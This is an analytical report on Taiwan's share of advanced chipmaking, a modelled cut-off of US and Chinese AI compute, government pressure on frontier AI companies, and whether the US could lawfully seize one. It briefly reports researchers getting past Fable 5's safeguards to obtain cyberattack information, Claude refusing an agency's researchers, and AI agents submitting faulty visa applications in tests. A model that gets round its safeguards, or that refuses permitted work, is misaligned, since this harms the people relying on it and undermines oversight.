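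SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs a Success* gives a different 90% figure, for TSMC alone. It reports that over 90% of the company's capacity, including its older processes, is in Taiwan.

| What is measured | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's share of all chip production | 20% | Vision of Humanity |
| Taiwan's share of foundry revenue | Over 60% | International Trade Administration |
| Taiwan's share of capacity at 16/14 nm and below | 68% | van Gerven |
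| Taiwan's share of capacity that uses EUV | 80% | van Gerven |
| Taiwan's share of leading-edge manufacturing | Over 90% | International Trade Administration |
| Share of TSMC's own capacity that is in Taiwan | Over 90% | SemiAnalysis |

For AI, even the higher figures may be too low. The OECD notes that AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running models, are made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes. According to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*, TSMC's factories in Taiwan meet nearly all of America's demand for computing power.

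Packaging is about as concentrated. TSMC packages most leading accelerators using a process called CoWoS, which joins the processor to its memory, and it does nearly all of this work in Taiwan. Taiwanese officials say the island's companies build about 90% of the world's AI servers, but that figure includes servers they assemble at plants abroad, which would keep running during a blockade until they ran out of chips.

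### What Arizona makes now

TSMC's first factory in Phoenix has been producing 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. At a ceremony there on December 4, 2026, Tim Cook said he expected the site to make over 100 million chips for Apple that year, and AMD's Lisa Su said her company had shipped millions of server processors from it (Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*). A hundred million phone chips is a smaller output than it sounds, because hundreds of them fit on one wafer.

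TSMC says only that its Arizona campus makes "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. If the figure is 30,000, Arizona's output equals about 2% of TSMC's total capacity, which exceeded 17 million wafers in 2025 (TSMC's *Fab Capacity*). The company's 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan alone should reach 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026).

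| Arizona plant | Process | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm | In volume production |
| Second | 3 nm | Installing machines, production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16, a further refinement | Machines due from September 2027, production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not yet certain | Early construction |
| Fifth | Not yet certain | Ground broken on December 4 |
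| First advanced packaging plant | Packaging | Early construction |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the date for the third factory's machines, and People News' *川普盛讚魏哲家「大人物」 台積電2650億美元布局曝最新進度* reports the packaging plant's progress. The full plan costs $265 billion and includes ten chip factories and two packaging plants.

In an emergency, TSMC could switch its first Arizona factory from phone chips to AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell processor uses a 4-nanometre process and joins two large pieces of silicon. A wafer has room for about 60 of these pieces. If 40 of them worked, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 4.8 million processors a year. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia sold about 3.8 million data centre processors in 2023. Demand is now several times higher, and the switch would take months, but Arizona could make far more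 silicon for AI than its share of TSMC's output suggests.

The silicon would then need packaging, which is the more immediate problem. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production in Arizona in early 2028. Intel has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico, but engineers would have to adapt the chip designs to Intel's methods. Most of the memory comes from South Korea, so its supply might also suffer if the war spread.

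### What China makes without Taiwan

China's leading foundry, SMIC, can make 7-nanometre chips and has made slightly more advanced ones. It uses older printing machines because ASML has never been allowed to sell EUV machines to China. Printing a single layer in several passes partly makes up for this, but it takes longer and ruins more chips.

Estimates of China's output are uncertain and go out of date quickly. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's output of computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He expected the share to shrink because Nvidia would improve its chips faster and sell more of them.

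Some Chinese chips were partly made in Taiwan. CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than 2 million pieces of silicon for Huawei, which had ordered them through other companies. Huawei also stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese companies now have to make more of that memory themselves, and the supply of it may limit their output of AI chips as much as SMIC's production does.

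EUV machines would remove one of the main obstacles to China making advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### Chips already installed and chips still to come

A cut-off would reduce the supply of new chips but leave companies with the ones they have already installed. Suppose American companies have 100 units of computing power and plan to double their total each year. They would add 300 units over two years, for a total of 400. If a cut-off lets through only 10% of those additions, they add 30 and end up with 130, which is more than they started with but only about a third of what they planned.

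Now suppose a rival starts with a stock of 20 and makes another 10 a year at home, so that it has 40 after two years. The American lead, which was 5 to 1 at the start, would have grown to 10 to 1 without the cut-off, but instead it shrinks to about 3 to 1. The cut-off improves the rival's relative position but still leaves it far behind.

Whether it ever catches up depends mainly on which country adds more chips each year. If both supplies stay steady, the time needed is the gap between the two stocks divided by the difference between the two yearly supplies. With a gap of 80, the results are:

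| American additions per year | Rival's additions per year | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | Never |
| 15 | 30 | 5.3 years |
| 0 | 10 | 8 years |
| 0 | 30 | 2.7 years |

The rival's domestic chip supply must therefore be both steady and larger than what the United States can still get from Arizona, Intel and Samsung.

By published estimates, China is considerably worse off than the rival in this example. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so if America's stock is 100, China's is about 6. If American companies plan to add 100 in the first year and Huawei makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, China would add roughly 4 from domestic production. This conversion is rough, because Nvidia also sells to other countries and has American competitors. At 4 a year, China would need about 23 years to catch up, even if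 the United States got no new chips.

China would catch up much sooner if it doubled its output every year, during the fifth year if American companies got nothing and during the sixth if they got 10 a year. So a cut-off would help China most if it lasted a long time and Chinese factories kept expanding quickly. Expanding that quickly would be difficult in a war, since the factories still need some foreign parts and materials.

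Assuming that the American stock would double each year may understate its growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a stock of 100 would reach 1,089 in two years. With only 10% of the planned additions, it would reach 199, which is 82% below plan. The faster American companies expect to grow, the larger the share of their planned capacity China could take away by stopping new chips.

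Installed chips also wear out. If 10% failed each year, a country that added 10 chips a year could sustain no more than 100, because at that point it would be losing chips as fast as it added them. A country that added 4 a year could sustain only 40. After many years the original stock would matter very little, and the American lead would depend almost entirely on which country made more chips.

How soon companies felt the shortage would depend on how many uninstalled chips they had. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January 2026 that AI data centres were short of chips rather than power (Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*), but Dubach's review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts suggests that electricity is the tighter limit in the United States. If so, some companies may have chips they can't yet power, and a cut-off would take a few months longer to slow them down.

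### Whether captured factories would run

China's prospects would change if it could capture TSMC's factories and keep them working. Keeping them working would be hard because a modern chip goes through hundreds of steps over several months, and a serious fault in any one of them can ruin it. In 2025, in peacetime and with every supplier willing to help, a power cut at a gas supplier stopped TSMC's Arizona factory for several hours. DIGITIMES reported that the stoppage forced TSMC to scrap thousands of wafers and wiped out 99% of the factory's profit for the quarter.

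The EUV machines, for which China has no working replacement, would probably stop first, because each has more than 100,000 parts and ASML would no longer service it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC can also disable the machines remotely.

The factories also use light-sensitive chemicals that come mostly from Japan, as well as foreign silicon wafers and very pure gases. Chinese suppliers could replace some of these, but even a slightly different chemical can force engineers to adjust the whole process. The software for designing the most advanced chips comes mainly from American companies. Nvidia would be very unlikely to send its designs to a factory under Chinese control, so the factories would need Chinese designs adapted to TSMC's process.

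Beijing would then have to persuade the staff to cooperate. SemiAnalysis reports that 87% of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees work in Taiwan. Many might find it hard to leave, but soldiers can't easily tell whether an engineer is failing to solve a problem or choosing not to.

Even a factory that kept running would gradually fall behind. Wei told investors in July that developing a new process, building the factories for it and raising production now takes five to seven years. Without TSMC's researchers and foreign toolmakers, captured factories might never get beyond the processes they were using on the day of the invasion.

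Still, China could benefit from capturing the factories even if only some of them worked. If it got a tenth of TSMC's expected 3-nanometre capacity running, it would produce 18,000 wafers a month of better chips than SMIC can make. Older production lines might be easier to restart, since Chinese engineers already know similar machines, and SMIC could use their equipment for parts. These possibilities make capture more attractive than it first appears, but China couldn't count on any of them when planning a war.

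### A war that comes before AGI

The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that most AI forecasts assume a conflict over Taiwan would mainly be about AI, but argues there is a decent chance of a war that has little to do with AI, before either government takes AGI seriously. At the time, Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave about a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, which implies about a 19% chance of one in 2028 or 2029 if none happens before 2028. The author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it. American officials have since become more doubtful about an invasion before 2028. But the markets probably didn't count blockades, which could also cut off the chip supply.

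The post cites two very different estimates of the damage. In one, other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

The author is unsure which country would come out ahead. A war would disrupt Chinese factories less than Taiwanese ones, because the United States would struggle to halt Chinese production without bombing the factories. But China's output isn't very competitive yet, and Washington would almost certainly end chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling. If each country disabled the other's factories, the United States might benefit from having more chips already installed. The author thinks the result depends on how fast American production grows compared with Chinese production. The example above supports this, but it leaves out prices, repairs and many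 other details, and the author would like to see someone model the question properly.

The author also worries about a settlement in which the factories survive and become leverage in negotiations. To end a blockade, Washington might relax its export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. A government that didn't expect AGI might see this as a small concession, or as a new market for American companies. China could then gain more from the negotiations than from capturing the factories or cutting off the supply. This is one of the post's best points, because most calculations of who gains from a cut-off assume that export controls would stay in place.

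In the comments, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* objected that the post misrepresented when the group expected AI to take off. The author changed the text to say that only some of the forecasters put their median date for superintelligence in the 2030s, and added that anyone confident of rapid progress before 2030 should give the argument less weight. Another reader pointed out that the 15-year estimate dated from 2022, before chip production began in Arizona. Others discussed whether Taiwan could deter an attack with missiles or by reviving the secret nuclear weapons programme it ended in the 1980s under American pressure. A sceptic replied that trying to build nuclear weapons would make war highly probable.

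Readers also worried that China could sabotage American power plants or factories, which would make installed chips less safe than the example assumes.

### How the answer changes as American production grows

TrendForce expected America's share of advanced capacity, at 16/14 nanometres and below, to rise from 12% to 17% by 2027. A later forecast is 22% by 2030 (I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*). Wei says that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once the factories it had planned as of 2025 are complete (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*). The last three of those factories aren't due to start mass production until after 2030. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. In her article for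 the Council on Foreign Relations, Hsiao doubts that the factories will make a meaningful difference in time, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

Suppose again that American companies have a stock of 100 and plan to reach 400 in two years. The table uses each forecast as the share of their planned additions that would still arrive if Taiwan's supply stopped.

| Share that still arrives | Basis | Stock after two years | Compared with the plan |
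|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | The earlier example | 130 | 33% |
| 22% | TrendForce's forecast for 2030 | 166 | 42% |
| 30% | TSMC's plan for Arizona | 190 | 48% |
| 50% | Trump's expectation | 250 | 63% |

Even TSMC's plan would leave American companies with less than half of the computing power they wanted. But the shares in the table aren't fully interchangeable. AI companies could get more computing power than the table suggests by outbidding phone makers for American-made chips, or much less if nobody could package those chips.

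TSMC also plans to keep much of its business in Taiwan rather than move it all to Arizona. On its October 2026 earnings call, it said it would build 13 advanced chip and packaging factories in Taiwan over the next few years, and another five or six abroad. The Stimson Center expects American chip designers to rely on Taiwan for most of their best products in the meantime, and thinks the United States would probably need decades to develop similar advantages.

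But American factories only have to outproduce China's, not replace Taiwan's, to stop China from catching up. TSMC's first Arizona factory may already be large enough for that if it were used mainly for AI chips. Until a large packaging plant opens in the United States, though, American companies could have plenty of Arizona silicon that they couldn't turn into working accelerators. For the next year or two, opening such a plant could therefore matter more than building another chip factory.

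## What the US and Chinese governments have done to control AI companies

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had both changed what frontier AI companies could sell, release or agree to, though neither was known to have seized one. Washington did this mainly through disputes and improvised measures that began in February 2026, while Beijing relied on powers it had built up over several years.

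### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company didn't agree by that Friday (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

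Hegseth probably wanted Claude without the contract's limits, although he could have gone further and demanded that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safety training. It is unclear whether the Act allows either demand. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a believable threat might be enough. Other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to them for classified work.

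When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" instead of using the Act as he had threatened. Officials normally reserve that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He issued the formal determination on March 3, four days after announcing it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The switch was awkward, because an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, whereas the designation treated it as a danger.

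Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and ruled that the administration had illegally retaliated against the company for its public views on AI safety. The New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

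On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority therefore decided that the law applied even if Anthropic meant no harm. It thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that Claude would fail soldiers in combat, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought this law also required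 malicious intent.

The ruling could affect many other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection would also count as a risk. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that its decision would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor".

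Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

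Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, in one of the largest public offerings in history, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader description than the original two limits.

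The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael said the Pentagon does not use Claude today for "war activities" or its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses. Nine months after Hegseth's threat, the government had punished Anthropic but had not made it drop its two limits.

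### Voluntary testing and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 asked AI companies for help but did not require it. He had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the final order, the National Security Agency (NSA) manages classified tests of how well models can hack. A developer can ask whether its model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and can then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

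Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but backed by significant new institutions. A company that takes part may learn little about how officials judged its model. Wilson Sonsini notes that the government will share results only "as appropriate", has no deadline for replying and has not defined a standard for deciding which models are covered. These gaps give a developer little basis for challenging a decision.

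Ten days after signing, the administration used a compulsory power instead. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had released Fable to the public on June 9, with safeguards that the more powerful Mythos lacked. Amazon researchers then got Fable to provide information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and Amazon reportedly alerted the White House.

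Lutnick used export controls, which can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it turned both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process. Outsiders can't easily tell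 whether the order was justified, because the full evidence is still classified or disputed and Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem.

Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, ending an order that had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for Mythos, Fable and future models. The order therefore gave Washington influence over models that Anthropic hadn't yet built. Anthropic also changed Fable so that an older model would handle some cybersecurity questions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

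It may have influenced Anthropic's competitors too. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch until July. Sam Altman complained that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but officials had just taken a competitor's best model offline. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access to new models, even though the executive order describes this as voluntary.

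### Proposals for public ownership

The US government's best precedent for taking a stake in an AI company is its stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan kept his job, and about two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government a stake of roughly 10% in return for $8.9 billion, most of it subsidies Intel had already been promised. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By April 2026 it was the largest shareholder in both Intel and the rare earth miner MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026).

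In June 2026, Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would use a one-time tax to put half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. The stock would give ordinary Americans dividends, votes and representation on company boards. Three days later, Trump raised the idea of government stakes, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," but he set out no terms.

Altman had already been privately suggesting a government stake to officials, according to Lichtenberg. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion in 2026, which gave it a reason to welcome the government as a shareholder. Lichtenberg suggests that a stake in companies losing so much money might amount to a bailout. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system.

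The US government's stake in Intel is an imperfect precedent for taking one in OpenAI or Anthropic. The government had promised Intel billions of dollars in subsidies and could ask for shares in return, but it has promised no comparable subsidies to the frontier AI companies. It would have to buy shares, take them through a tax as Sanders proposes, or obtain them in exchange for favours such as contracts and export licences. Anthropic's listing makes its shares easier to buy but doesn't lower their price. If the terms resembled Intel's, officials would also have very little say in which models the company trained.

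One draft bill, by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. Paul Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, sees this as early contingency planning rather than an immediate policy. Sanders's bill and Blackburn's draft would both have to start again in the new Congress in January 2027.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

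On September 29, four days after Anthropic lost its appeal, it joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised in the one-page document to monitor their models during training and use and to stop them from hacking other systems. Each agreed to have an internal team check that its controls worked, to hire an outside auditor and to give its board a role in oversight.

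The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), he described the approach as "self-policing". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary promises can still shape what people consider reasonable behaviour, even for companies that didn't sign. After an accident, that could make it harder for an AI company to defend having had no outside auditor.

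On October 4, Trump created a task force to coordinate AI policy. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he now wants officials to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Emil Michael, the official who calls Anthropic a danger to the military's supply chain, is one of the vice chairs, so he also helps to shape policy for the whole industry.

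The task force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they should arrive in early February 2027. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study risks in three areas, including who controls AI models and who is accountable for them, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards.

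Compulsory reporting would partly reverse one of Trump's decisions. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report their training activities and safety test results. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

Clayton says Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and he talks as if it already is. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton says the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected patch their systems and to prevent it from happening again. This sounds more like an instruction than a request, though the Accord gives officials no power to issue instructions.

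### How Beijing steers its AI companies

Beijing already does much of the steering that Triolo expects. The Communist Party has organisations inside most large private companies, and the state sometimes also takes a small stake with special rights. Since 2021 a state-backed investor has owned 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, one of the country's leading AI developers, and has appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors.

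Beijing also controls which AI services reach the Chinese public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard from 2024, a developer must write at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The authorities had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

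China's registration system gives officials more routine power over releases than Trump's voluntary tests do, but much of the system concerns politically forbidden content rather than dangerous capabilities. The 2023 rules also exempt research and services that the Chinese public can't use. Beijing could still stop a company from publishing a powerful model's weights abroad, but it would need to use powers other than registration.

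Chinese officials can influence training through the supply of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Technical problems forced the company to return to Nvidia's, which delayed the model. That November Reuters reported that Beijing had required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and had ordered the removal of foreign chips from projects less than 30% complete. The reported plan to ban the use of foreign foundries would take this policy further. These measures support China's chip industry, but they can also slow the AI companies that Beijing wants to help.

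The Chinese state can also influence AI companies as a customer and a supplier of computing power. It is pushing large state-owned companies to expand their computing power, and its latest five-year plan provides for public agencies to buy and lease computing services, according to The Cairo Review. A private company may find it hard to refuse a request from officials who supply its chips and buy its products.

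Triolo finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work. But in June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. This claim is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic publicly refused a military request, but no leading Chinese developer is known to have done so. Chinese developers may have received few such requests, agreed to them, or objected only in private.

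Beijing also restricts travel by AI specialists. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports.

These restrictions can reach companies that have moved out of China. Manus, which makes an AI agent, started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry began reviewing the deal in January 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April, Chinese regulators prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

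Beijing has so many tools that it rarely needs to take over a company to change how it behaves. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a huge payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticized them in public. He gave up control of Ant in January 2023, but the government did not nationalize the company.

Beijing also seems to understand that a takeover might drive researchers away. The Cairo Review cites official plans for better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes. A 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private firms in the economy. Triolo thinks the more realistic danger is that officials will gradually interfere so much that the companies become less dynamic.

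### The two records compared

The table sorts these measures by what they let each government control. "Information" covers what companies have to report, and "access" covers whether officials can examine or use a model themselves.

| Type of control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Mostly voluntary since Trump cancelled Biden's order, though Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to report malicious activity | Companies must submit assessments when they register public services |
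| Access | Voluntary testing for up to 30 days before release | Officials can test a model during registration |
| Release | Export controls took two models offline for 18 days, and OpenAI delayed another on request | Companies must register many services before a public launch |
| Use | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for limiting military use | Officials decide which political content a model must refuse to produce |
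| Ownership | Stakes in Intel and other suppliers, but only proposals for frontier AI companies | A 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, and a ban on selling Manus to Meta |

The Chinese government's control is more routine, because companies expect to deal with officials before they launch a product. The US government has fewer standing rules, so its interventions are harder to predict. For example, Anthropic worked with the US government on testing Fable before its release but still had to withdraw it three days after it came out.

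American companies can resist their government more effectively than Chinese ones, though. Anthropic defeated one designation in court, kept its limits on military use and criticised the government throughout. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so companies there are much less likely to win a similar case. Beijing therefore has less reason to seize companies, while Washington might have more if judges kept blocking its milder measures.

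Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic is the closest either government has publicly come to testing whether it would seize a frontier AI company. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to meet a military demand, and Anthropic openly refused. He then tried to stop the military from using Claude, rather than take control of the company.

This is evidence that a serious refusal does not always lead to a takeover. But excluding Anthropic was practical only because OpenAI, xAI and others were willing to supply the military. A government that depended on a single company's model could not easily exclude that company.

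Mythos comes closer to that situation. In May Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" because it is good at finding software flaws, and the NSA has reportedly used it. Anthropic was already cooperating on this work, so officials had no need to force the company. Nobody yet knows what officials would do if a company refused to hand over a model they considered irreplaceable.

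China's record contains no public refusal of this kind, so it is even weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if persuasion failed. Neither government has faced that decision during a war with the other, or when it believed superintelligence was only months away.

The American cases suggest that stopping a company is much easier than making it cooperate. Fable went offline within hours of a single letter, but nine months of threats, blacklisting and litigation did not get the Pentagon a version of Claude without Anthropic's two limits. A government that only wanted to prevent a dangerous release would therefore gain little from seizing the company. Seizure would be more tempting if officials wanted the company to build something its managers had refused to make, but then they would also need its engineers to keep working.

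## Whether a government could lawfully seize an AI company and keep it working

American law lets a president require an AI company to fill the government's orders before those of other customers, but he probably could not take over the company without a new statute. Even a lawful takeover would not oblige the company's researchers to stay.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) contains two main powers. The first lets the government place "rated" orders, which a company must fill before anyone else's. If computing power were short, the Pentagon's requests to Claude would run before other customers'. Rozenshtein calls this power the Act's workhorse, and officials already use it to buy software.

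The second power goes further, because the president can make a company accept a contract and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence needs. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. Officials have otherwise hardly used the allocation power since the 1950s, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

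Rozenshtein thinks the legality of an order to an AI company depends largely on whether the government wants an existing product or a changed one. Under the regulations, a company can normally reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits, government lawyers would say that the model was the same and only the terms of sale were different. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive, though the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

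An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress meant to grant that power, it should have said so clearly. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could argue that the First Amendment protects its training choices as expression, but courts haven't settled this question.

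Neither power transfers ownership. The original Act of 1950 let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A company under a DPA order therefore keeps its shareholders, board and staff. Before using the allocation power to control the general distribution of a material, as a plan to pool the whole industry's chips would, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

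### Whether Congress has renewed the Act

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025, Congress extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026)). A draft of the stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2 would have extended it to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026)). The final law seems to have kept this extension, since Trump used the Act on October 22 to offer financial incentives for oil production (Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026)).

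In early December, the Act is therefore probably in force but days from expiring. Congress could extend it again, along with the many other laws that expire the same day. If Congress misses the deadline, the president will lose the Act's main compulsory powers until Congress renews them. Those powers lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 and for ten months from October 1990, a period that included the Gulf War.

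A House bill would make more lasting changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would extend the Act to 2031 and allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by August. Presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, so the new condition would restrain them less than it seems to.

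The Act can also help companies that want to cooperate. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war* reports that in June 2026 Trump invoked a section on "voluntary agreements" to bring munitions makers together. Companies that join such an agreement get some protection from antitrust law, so a president could use the same section to let AI companies pool computing power.

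### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills so that weapons production would continue. The companies' presidents stayed on as the government's operating managers, and the mills ran much as before. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Truman could seize the mills only with authority from the Constitution or Congress, and that neither had given it to him.

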